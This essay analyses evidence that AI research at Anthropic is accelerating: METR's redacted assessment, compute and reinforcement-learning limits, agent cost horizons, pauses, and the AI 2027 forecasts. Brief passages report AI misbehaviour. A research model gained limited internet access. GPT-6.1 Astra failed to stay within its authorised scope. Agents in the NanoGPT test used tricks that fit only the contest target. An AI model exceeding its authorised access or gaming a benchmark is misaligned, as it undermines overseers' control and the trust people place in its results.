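METR's list of what it saw includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, gains in the efficiency of training methods, and internal documents on research that Claude had done by itself. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes the list at length. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, but Anthropic excluded the most sensitive topics.

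In return, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that evidence had been removed and that its conclusions depended on it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

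METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than it would like. Even people who saw the evidence interpreted it differently. Zinner (2026) notes in *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?* that the conclusion is the view of most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment.

### How METR compared the slopes

The main published evidence of faster progress is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The two indexes share few benchmarks, so their scores are not directly comparable. Like Epoch AI, Anthropic fits two straight lines to the scores and divides the later slope by the earlier one.

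METR put that ratio at 1.9 for the period since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. dprkay (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart in several ways and reports in *dprkay's Shortform* that the later line rises by about 29 points a year. The ratio implies that the earlier line rose by about 15 points a year, so Anthropic gained about as much in the year to October 2026 as in the two years before.

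Anthropic had reported a ratio of 1.7 in the system card (the technical document that accompanies a model) for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that the public cannot use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and reports that Anthropic finished training them between July and October.

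The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is only about three points a year. The later line covers 12 months, so a few high scores near its end can move it that far. Two of the unreleased models on the chart have the same dates as public models, and dprkay infers that they are versions of the same underlying models. They score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than the public models, which is about three weeks of progress at the new pace, so they add little independent evidence.

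METR repeated the calculation with other benchmarks, statistical methods and selections of models. Most results were near 2, but they ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

### A jump, a late start or a faster pace

Claude Mythos Preview scored far above the earlier trend. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* puts the jump at more than eight months of progress in two months. Toby Ord, who proposed the half-life model, argues that Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which tends to bring a one-off gain. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, reports that after allowing for that gain, Ord finds the pace rose only 1.4-fold.

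A rough calculation makes this plausible. A pace 1.4 times the old one would be about 21 points a year, which leaves eight of the 29 points for the jump. Eight points took about six months at the old pace, which matches the six-month lead gained by making eight months of progress in two. But METR's data do not support a jump with no change of pace afterwards. dprkay expected a jump followed by a moderate acceleration, and found that a jump and a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fit the scores quite well.

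The comparison with rivals raises a different doubt. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread dating from 2024, nostalgebraist attributes the difference to timing. The 2024 break in the public index was mainly an acceleration at OpenAI, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Anthropic may have had the same speed-up from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later.

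Epoch AI's public index is compatible with this, because the best score kept rising at its earlier pace in the first half of 2026. If AI assistance had doubled the speed of the whole industry, some sign of it should have appeared in those months, but the index would not show an acceleration confined to Anthropic's newest internal models.

METR says the lower ratio could also arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. An unusually slow start would make the acceleration look larger, because it is measured relative to the old pace. If Anthropic's normal pace had been 18 points a year instead of 15, the same recent progress would be a 1.6-fold acceleration. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked public data hoping to cast doubt on METR's result, but was convinced by it.

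AECI also consists mainly of tasks whose answers are easy to check. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warns the acceleration may not extend to messier work. Naam adds that outsiders cannot test this because Anthropic has not published real-world usage data as detailed as OpenAI's. But an index can also understate progress. METR notes that mathematics scores have not begun rising much faster, although AI systems have recently solved problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

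These objections suggest that 1.9 is in the upper half of a plausible range rather than the middle, at least on the published scores. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that those scores are only the part of the case that Anthropic did not redact. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. That is a reason to give METR's judgment some weight, but nobody outside METR and Anthropic can say how much.

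### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute was already growing, but steady growth produces a steady rise in scores. For compute to have made scores rise faster, its own growth would have had to speed up. This does not fully answer Ord, because compute can grow at a constant average rate and still arrive in large steps, and Mythos may have been one of them.

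METR thinks other causes, such as new staff, data or research ideas, probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, but it does not think they explain why the faster pace has continued. It guesses that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If 80% refers to the extra speed, and progress is twice as fast as before, AI alone would make it 1.8 times as fast. If progress is 1.3 times as fast, AI alone would make it 1.24 times as fast.

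Most of the reasoning behind the 80% is missing from the public version. The published part includes statements by Anthropic's researchers, one of whom said they find promising directions because people can try ten ideas with Claude and see what works. The timing also fits, since the acceleration began around when Claude became able to write code for hours without help, but nostalgebraist's explanation fits the same dates. In early 2026, Claude did almost none of Anthropic's research from start to finish, and by August it did about a quarter, under supervision, so autonomous research cannot have started the acceleration. METR's interviewees attributed the gain mainly to AI assistance.

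Staff gave much higher estimates of their own productivity. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers these answers very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought, and because faster individuals do not speed up the whole company by the same factor. If half of a project's duration is spent waiting for experiments, a researcher who does everything else 12 times as fast finishes the project only about 1.8 times as fast.

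METR (2026) had raised similar objections in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, where it criticised the sample size, wording and answer options of a staff survey and cited its own research on how badly people answer such questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that a fourfold gain, taken literally, would mean that AI is worth as much as having every employee do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The post considers that very unlikely for the models of the time. Counts of code can also mislead. Anthropic's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they once had, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

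Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, nevertheless argues that a doubling requires large individual gains. She took no part in her colleagues' assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Her argument uses effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods.

Suppose that compute and better methods each contribute one unit of growth a year. If compute's contribution stays the same, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total from two to four. If methods initially contribute twice as much as compute, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast to double the total.

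Research on methods needs both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes they matter equally, so research output is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and experiment compute. With fixed compute, tripling the output takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it, she gets four to nine times the labour. She raises this to roughly ten times because discoveries become harder as researchers use up the easier ones.

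Her result is close to the 12-fold gain in the polls, but the agreement depends heavily on the square root. If labour counts for two thirds of research output and compute for one third, tripling the output takes about five times as much labour. If the weights are reversed, it takes 27 times as much. The calculation makes a 12-fold gain less implausible, but it doesn't show that the polls are a reliable measurement.

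### When progress feeds on itself

If the pace doubled only once, the doubling time could be shorter but still constant. If five index points correspond to one doubling of task length, as they roughly do on the public index, Anthropic went from one doubling every four months to one every two. Forecasters could draw a new straight line from October 2025, unless each improvement in AI speeds up the next one, because the doubling time would then keep changing.

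*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by METR's Tom Cunningham and colleagues, defines a self-sustaining acceleration as one that AI systems can produce without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. Whether an acceleration sustains itself depends on elasticities, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. Feedback alone is not enough, since many technologies help to improve themselves. According to the paper, full automation of AI research is not sufficient either, though people often assume it is.

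In a simple model of this kind, a doubling of effective compute improves AI and so raises research output, but the next doubling requires more research because the easier discoveries are gone. With outside inputs fixed, progress accelerates only if research output rises by a larger factor than the research required.

The examples below assume that the latest doubling took four months and that the next one needs 30% more research.

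| Gain in research output from better AI | Gain from more staff and compute | Length of the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | none | 3.7 months |
| 20% | none | 4.3 months |
| 20% | 20% | 3.6 months |

With a 40% gain from AI, the acceleration sustains itself, and the fifth doubling in the series takes three months if the percentages stay the same. With a 20% gain, progress slows unless the company adds people or compute.

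If the company keeps expanding, progress can accelerate even though AI's contribution is too small to sustain the acceleration alone. The acceleration would eventually stop, because shorter doublings leave less time to hire and add compute during each one. If outside inputs keep growing by 20% every four months, the doubling time in the example eventually settles at about 1.8 months.

Anthropic's recent record could reflect either kind of acceleration, because its compute was still growing. Even if the 80% figure for AI's share is accurate, it doesn't show which kind occurred, because it only describes the causes of the current pace. The condition depends on how much the next improvement in AI will add, compared with how much harder research will have become.

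METR looked for obstacles that might stop further progress in the next 12 months, including limits on algorithms, data, training compute and compute for experiments. It saw no evidence of a significant one. However, its understanding changed several times as it received more details, and it is not confident in the result. Anthropic redacted the analysis of these bottlenecks, which would be the most useful part for estimating whether research is getting harder faster than AI is getting better at doing it.

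### Anthropic's own statements

Anthropic tracks its pace of progress because its safety policy contains a threshold for dramatically faster progress. According to Cotra's summary, Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. AI must also be a plausible cause of the speedup, and compute or other inputs must not explain it. Anthropic's public position changed quickly in the second half of 2026.

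| Date | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Risk Report | research is faster, but not yet twice as fast |
| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold |
| By early November | System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | a speed-up of 1.7-fold |
| Early November | Amended stock-market prospectus | it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | this model does not meet the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
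| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | it has met the threshold |

The August report already warned that Anthropic had become less confident that it was below the threshold because its most concrete tests were becoming saturated, according to Benzinga (2026). Rodriguez contrasts Anthropic's statement that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2" with the 1.97 that METR calculated from the company's private numbers. The two are literally consistent, and METR's interval is so wide that the difference between 1.97 and 2 is not statistically meaningful. If AI caused 80% of that acceleration, AI alone would have sped up progress by a factor of just under 1.8.

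The last two statements are compatible because they refer to different things. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the system card assesses one model, whereas Anthropic based the determination of 10 November on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models. Anthropic explicitly did not base the determination on what it had observed from current models. McCandlish had promised a separate report with Anthropic's own analysis of the pace, which could show how much of the determination comes from measurement and how much from expectation.

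## Compute, cost and pauses as limits on the trend

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the recent speed-up at Anthropic. But compute for the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year for as long as METR's chart has existed, and this steady growth may have produced the steady doublings. If so, the doublings will continue only while companies can keep multiplying the compute they buy.

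### From compute to task length

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, put this idea into equations. They write the 50% horizon Y as a function of effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the training methods. Companies improve A by running experiments, which also use compute. With a standard formula from the economics of research, the growth rate of A soon settles at a fixed multiple m of the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experiments also keep the same shares of total compute, then

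growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + m) × growth rate of total compute

Here γ (gamma) measures how strongly the horizon responds to training compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at about 0.45, so ten times the compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long if the methods stay the same. Doubling the horizon without better methods takes 4.6 times the compute.

If compute grows fourfold a year and methods become an estimated 3.5 times as efficient, effective compute grows 14-fold and the time horizon 3.3-fold, which means the horizon doubles every seven months. This matches METR's trend because the 3.5 was calculated from that trend. The estimate is also uncertain, with an interval from about twofold to 37-fold, but an earlier study found a similar figure without using time horizons. If compute grew only twofold a year, methods would also improve more slowly, and the horizon would double every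 14 months.

Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose models differ in size but share nearly the same training methods. Within each family, the logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation, or 95% after an adjustment for how well the amount of training data suited each model's size. They don't treat the test as decisive, because the line flattened somewhat at the top and they inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores.

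The most debatable assumption is that compute rather than labour limits research. This rules out the possibility that AI systems working as researchers could sustain an acceleration without more compute. Adding human staff to the equations changes little, since halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%. But that version does not include AI systems that do the work of many researchers. There is also little evidence on how companies divide their compute. Epoch AI compared final training runs with total research spending at only three companies and could not establish a pattern.

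### The delay from a compute slowdown

Whitfill and colleagues based future compute on OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, which The Information reported in 2025. In these projections, compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and then slows. A one-month horizon at 50% success would then arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 as the old trend predicts. At 80% success, it would arrive seven years later than the old trend predicts.

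A slowdown delays distant milestones the most because more of the progress towards them comes after it begins. If the doubling time rises from seven to 14 months at the end of 2028, a horizon due at the end of 2029 arrives a year late, and one due at the end of 2031 arrives three years late. The delays also grow if extra compute has diminishing returns. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for the flattening in their data, the delay for a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven.

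GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about a working week is already ahead of part of this forecast. At the 3.6-month doubling time Faisal reports, the horizon would reach a month of work in spring 2027, well before the projected slowdown. The one-week horizon would still be ahead of the delayed schedule even if the estimates of how long the tasks take humans had large errors.

Compute growth alone does not explain the faster pace. If γ is 0.45 and compute grows fourfold a year, the horizon can grow tenfold a year only if training methods become about 40 times as efficient every year, instead of 3.5 times. Either training methods improved much faster after 2024, or a given amount of compute began to have a larger effect on task length.

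### The one-time expansion of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning could be the reason. Ord points out in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that reinforcement learning initially used so little compute compared with pretraining that developers could expand it enormously at almost no extra cost.

In the table, pretraining always costs one unit, and each row has ten times as much reinforcement learning as the one above.

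| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Increase over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09-fold |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8-fold |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5-fold |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2-fold |

If a company's training compute grows fourfold a year, six months' growth is enough for the first hundredfold expansion of reinforcement learning, from 0.01 to 1 times the compute used for pretraining. The next hundredfold expansion takes nearly three years. Ord uses the first two rows to illustrate the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3. By July 2025, xAI reported using about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining on Grok 4, and in October Ord thought the other leading developers were not far behind.

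He also argues that reinforcement learning uses compute inefficiently. In OpenAI's charts for o1, 100 times as much compute per answer raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. Because the second slope is half as steep, matching the first gain would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. He roughly estimates that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much. Developers had already scaled up reinforcement learning by about that factor while at most doubling their total training compute, but they could not afford to do it again.

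Ord expects gains to slow appreciably from 2027. He allows for continued gains in 2026 because the largest developers could still expand reinforcement learning perhaps tenfold before it matches the scale of pretraining, and then tenfold again.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure is thin, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 charts and Ord had to read the slopes from a few points. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In one study of reinforcement learning, a newer method gained more than twice as much as an older one from the same increase in compute, although at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3.

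Pretraining may also have room to grow. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of progress came from later stages of training alone. This supports Ord's account of the past. But SemiAnalysis adds that OpenAI has since fixed its problems with pretraining, which gives the company a second way to improve its models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* took a middle position, predicting that limits on compute would slow the trend somewhat and that more investment in algorithms would make up part of the loss.

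The data so far do not contradict Ord, because the slowdown he expects has not had time to happen. They are evidence against a clear return to the old pace in 2026, but some doubt remains because a doubling time of 3.6 months with an unknown starting year could hide slower growth in the latest months. The slowdown Ord expects conflicts most directly with METR's tentative finding that Anthropic faces no significant obstacle in the next 12 months, a period that covers most of 2027.

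AI would still have very long horizons by 2030 if they returned to the old pace of doubling every seven months. If the best horizon was 40 hours in September 2026, it would reach about 2,100 hours by the start of 2030, or a year of full-time work. It would reach about 290 hours, or seven working weeks, if it doubled every 14 months, and more than 40 working years if it doubled every 3.6 months.

### Spending, chips and power in 2026

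Companies were still expanding quickly in 2026. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion in capital spending that year, 77% more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Nvidia's quarterly revenue more than doubled in the year to July 2026, to $96.2 billion, as Fortune reported in *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026). In September, Epoch AI put the capacity of the largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts.

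With spending growth of 77%, fourfold growth in training compute would require a further factor of 2.3 from cheaper computation or from giving training a larger share of the chips. *Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay, argues that companies cannot sustain the pace beyond about 2029 unless AI brings a transformative commercial success. It forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly, starting between 2027 and 2029. If the growth of horizons slows in proportion, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, a doubling time of four months would become 12 to 16 months.

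### The price of longer horizons

Companies can also improve results by letting a model do more computation on each task. METR runs agents until their performance stops improving, with little regard for cost. Its chart could therefore keep rising for a while after training gains slow, but with agents too expensive to use.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord tried to measure whether agents are becoming more expensive relative to people. The measure is an hourly cost, which is the cost of running an agent on a task at its 50% horizon divided by the hours a person would need. Rising costs per task are not a problem in themselves, because a person also costs eight times as much for an eight-hour job as for a one-hour job.

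Ord read the costs from a METR chart in which human engineers cost about $120 an hour. GPT-5 cost $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. The longer tasks therefore cost about 25 times as much, though they were less than three times as long. An attempt at a two-hour task cost $240 and failed half the time, so each success cost $480, twice the price of human work before any cost of checking the result. The hourly cost of o3 at its full horizon was $350.

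Models in the chart with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord calls this moderate evidence that real use will fall further behind METR's trend. The chart covered few models, and its prices for OpenAI's models were METR's estimates, which Ord suspects were several times too high. He also did not plot hourly cost against release date, although the claim is about how that cost changes over time.

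Epoch AI accepts that new abilities can be expensive at first, but it roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, o4-mini used 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used five million in December and cost about a third as much. These savings may partly reflect the use of benchmarks to measure ability, since small models trained to imitate larger ones do unusually well on benchmarks and tend to be less robust elsewhere.

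The two positions are compatible. If an agent costs ten times as much as a person when it first completes a task, at Epoch AI's rate it becomes competitive 12 to 17 months later. That delay stays the same if new models always start at ten times the human cost. If the starting cost relative to people doubled every year, as Ord's argument suggests it might, the delay would grow by about four to five months a year. This would slow the trend in useful work without stopping it, since a four-month doubling time for what agents can do would become a little over five months for what they can do at a competitive price.

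### METR's expenditure horizon

In July, METR (2026) proposed a way to include cost directly. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it achieves the same improvement as people would. Agents achieve more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones, because they tend to find the easy improvements quickly and then run out of ideas.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight Nvidia chips. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. Two leading contributors told METR they spent around 140 hours on six improvements, which saved 9.8% in total. From these interviews and an AI model's estimates for other contributions, METR concluded that people need about 16 hours for each 1% improvement. At $150 an hour, this comes to roughly $2,500.

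Agents started from the March 2026 record, with up to $10,000 and five days per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvement that held up on retesting. The other models had expenditure horizons of $600 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 saved about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, but the changes that the contest's maintainer would have accepted accounted for only 50–60% of those savings. Some of the other changes were tricks that worked only for the contest's exact target. METR estimates that people have put $250,000 of labour into the contest, far more than Opus 4.8's horizon of $3,300.

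The results depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work.

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR says the models' ranking stays roughly the same, but GPT-5.5 leads at the lowest cost. The measure has no doubling time yet because the earliest models scored zero and METR has tested only a few others on a single problem.

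The figures may be too low. Experiments usually took up between 70% and 90% of the agents' spending, and many were probably wasteful, although METR does not expect a cheaper set-up to change the horizons much. The starting record already included improvements by AI, which left fewer easy ones to find. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. The experiment also leaves out people working with agents, which seems to account for most of the speed-up at Anthropic.

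In METR's data on the human contributors, the labour needed for a 1% improvement stayed about the same while the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. If ideas never became harder to find, training methods could keep improving at a steady rate with no growth in research inputs, and a compute slowdown would slow the trend less than Whitfill and colleagues calculate. METR doubts that the labour needed would stay the same over a wider range.

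### Pauses and withheld models

METR's chart places models by release date, so decisions about when to train and release them affect the trend too. OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model gained limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October.

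Pauses this short are very hard to detect in the data. If all progress stopped for a month, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would be about 18% shorter than otherwise. That difference is small compared with the measurement uncertainty: the upper bound of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 times the lower bound.

Withholding a finished model can distort the chart more. OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Suppose a company finishes a model every four months, with horizons of 40, 80 and 160 hours, and withholds the second. Its progress seems to stop for almost eight months, and then the horizon quadruples. If a pause also delays the third model by two months, the doubling time between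 the two released models is five months instead of four. Over eight doublings, the same delay would lengthen the doubling time only to four and a quarter months.

A constant gap between finishing and releasing models shifts the public trend without changing its slope, but a growing gap flattens it. If the gap grew from one month to seven over two years, outsiders would see 18 months of progress in 24 months, and a true doubling time of four months would look like 5.3 months. Safety concerns are likely to make the gap grow, since they apply most to the strongest models. thezvi argues that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview with no lasting acceleration, but that this explanation fails once its unreleased models are included.

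If only one company pauses, its rivals can still set new records, so the frontier trend may hardly change. A joint slowdown would affect the whole trend. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary one in September. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it.

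## AI 2027 and forecasts with shrinking doubling times

*AI 2027* is a scenario that depends on the doubling time of AI capabilities getting shorter. Scarcer compute, higher costs and pauses would all make it longer. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario in April 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the scenario has coding agents becoming good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially. AI then passes the human level around the middle of that year, and superintelligence follows by early 2028.

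The scenario's dates rest on a separate forecast, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), made with the forecasting company FutureSearch. It estimates when an AI company would first have a "superhuman coder". A company reaches this point when it can use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition does not cover deciding what to research. Lifland's overall median was 2030, Jurkovic's was 2028 and FutureSearch's was 2033. The scenario's date of early 2027 was earlier than all three medians, although 2027 was one of the most likely single years in the models.

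### From a 15-minute horizon to a superhuman coder

The simpler of the two models extends METR's series of time horizons until the horizon reaches a required length. It starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Lifland and Jurkovic set the doubling time in March 2025 at 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's seven months since 2019 and the faster pace since 2024.

The required horizon is mostly a matter of judgment. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would have to succeed 80% of the time on real tasks that take the best people six months. He raised this to ten years on METR's scale, because METR's tasks come with clearer feedback than real work and its contractors were slower than people who know the code. His 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic required only a month and a half, partly because METR's contractors had a horizon of 90 minutes.

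Both count working time, so a month is 160 hours and a year is 2,000. The table shows when the horizon reaches each requirement if nothing else changes.

| | Jurkovic: 1.5 months | Lifland: 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings needed | 9.9 | 16.3 |
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | December 2028 | April 2031 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | August 2027 | April 2028 |

Lifland gave a 45% chance to each of these two shapes and 10% to doublings that get slower. Jurkovic gave them 50%, 40% and 10%. They then added about four months for making the agents fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one because companies have better models internally than the public does. They also modeled AI speeding up its own development. With these adjustments, Lifland's median from the simple model was August 2027.

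Lifland put more weight on the benchmarks-and-gaps model. It starts from the point when agents match the best people on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning research problems, and estimates how much longer they need to handle month-long coding tasks. It then adds time for other ways real work is harder, such as large codebases, vague instructions without automatic tests, and several projects that depend on each other.

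The forecasters agreed fairly well on the time from RE-Bench to the long horizon. At the 2024 pace of progress, Jurkovic estimated 16 months, Lifland 18 and FutureSearch 12.7. But their estimates for the remaining gaps add up to about 17, 25 and 62 months respectively, so FutureSearch expected the superhuman coder last. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, Schwarz of FutureSearch likewise attributes FutureSearch's later date to different views of what building such a system would take. METR's chart could not settle that disagreement, because it does not measure the remaining gaps.

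### How infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less, the next two take 4.05 and 3.65 months. The time t needed for n doublings is the sum of a geometric series:

t = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) / (1 − 0.9) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n)

As n increases, 0.9^n approaches zero, so even an unlimited number of doublings takes no more than 45 months. In general, the limit is the first doubling time divided by the fraction by which each doubling shrinks. Solving for n gives the horizon h after t months:

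h = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

At 45 months, around the end of 2028, the bracketed term reaches zero and the horizon becomes infinite. After that, the formula gives meaningless complex numbers.

| Months since March 2025 | Constant 4.5-month doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.9 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 30 | 25 hours | 340 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 9,900 hours, or five working years |
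| 45 | 256 hours | infinite |

After 13 months, the two curves were still close together. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, about three hours with a wide interval, is compatible with both. The curves separate clearly only in 2027, at lengths for which METR has few tasks with measured human times. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo worried that METR would have basically given up on measuring horizons by 2027, and that nobody could then tell a steady exponential from a curve heading for infinity.

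If doubling times shrink, the difference between benchmarks and real work also has almost no effect on the forecast date. Lifland raises the required task length from six months to ten years, a factor of 20. This delays the superhuman coder by 19 months if doubling times are constant, but by less than five if they shrink. With shrinking doubling times, raising the requirement by another factor of 100, roughly Naam's estimate of how far *AI 2027* overstates real task lengths, would add only four more months.

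### The infinite-horizon argument

The main theoretical argument for shrinking doubling times is that some future AI will outperform people at tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite. Steady exponential growth never reaches infinity, so the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

Lifland and Jurkovic put this argument in a footnote in April 2025, with the serious caveat that METR measures how often an agent succeeds, not whether it does better than a person. METR's contractors completed slightly more than a fifth of the 12-hour tasks they attempted. An AI that completed 40% of those tasks would be clearly better than the contractors, yet its 50% horizon would be shorter than 12 hours. AI could therefore surpass people on tasks of every length and still have a finite horizon if it failed more often on longer tasks. By December, the AI Futures Project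 was giving this argument as its reason for preferring a superexponential trend, but noted that it depends on how one interprets the horizon.

METR's success curve shows how a horizon could grow explosively. Suppose an agent's odds of success on one-minute tasks are 16 to 1. If its odds halve each time the task length doubles (β = 1), its 50% horizon is 16 minutes. If β is 0.5, the horizon is a little over four hours, and if β is 0.25, it is more than 1,000 hours. An agent that became steadily less sensitive to task length would have shorter and shorter doubling times. Hamilton found no such flattening in METR's results.

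Even if the horizon must become infinite one day, the argument does not establish when the curve starts to steepen or how fast. If each doubling shrinks by 5% instead of 10%, the horizon becomes infinite after 90 months, in September 2032. If it shrinks by 20%, this happens after 22.5 months, in early 2027. A 10% shrinkage that starts only after ten constant doublings also gives September 2032. All of these curves are consistent with the argument, as is one that stays exponential until 2060.

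Lifland and Jurkovic also suggested that doubling the length of a task adds less difficulty when the task is already long. For a person, going from one-month to two-month tasks seems a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day tasks, because the extra month requires few new skills. This supports some steepening at long horizons, but it is a much weaker reason for steepening between 15 minutes and an hour, where their curve begins. They were also unsure whether it applies to AI.

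AI 2027's empirical evidence for shrinking doubling times was METR's finding that doubling has been faster since 2024. Kokotajlo later came to doubt that this showed superexponential growth. He pointed out that progress had also sped up on benchmarks for which nobody expects such growth. Like Ord, he thought the expansion of reinforcement learning was a more plausible cause and expected a slowdown.

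### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published the most detailed examination of the forecast, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. It covers both the text and the code, and its main objection is that past data hardly constrained the curve.

A Reddit user tested the effect of the starting horizon by reducing it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, a factor of 60 billion, and the most likely date for the superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026. With shrinking doubling times, the extra 36 doublings delay reaching Jurkovic's requirement by only 15 months, because the doublings can't take more than 45 months in total, however many there are. With a constant doubling time, the delay would be more than 13 years.

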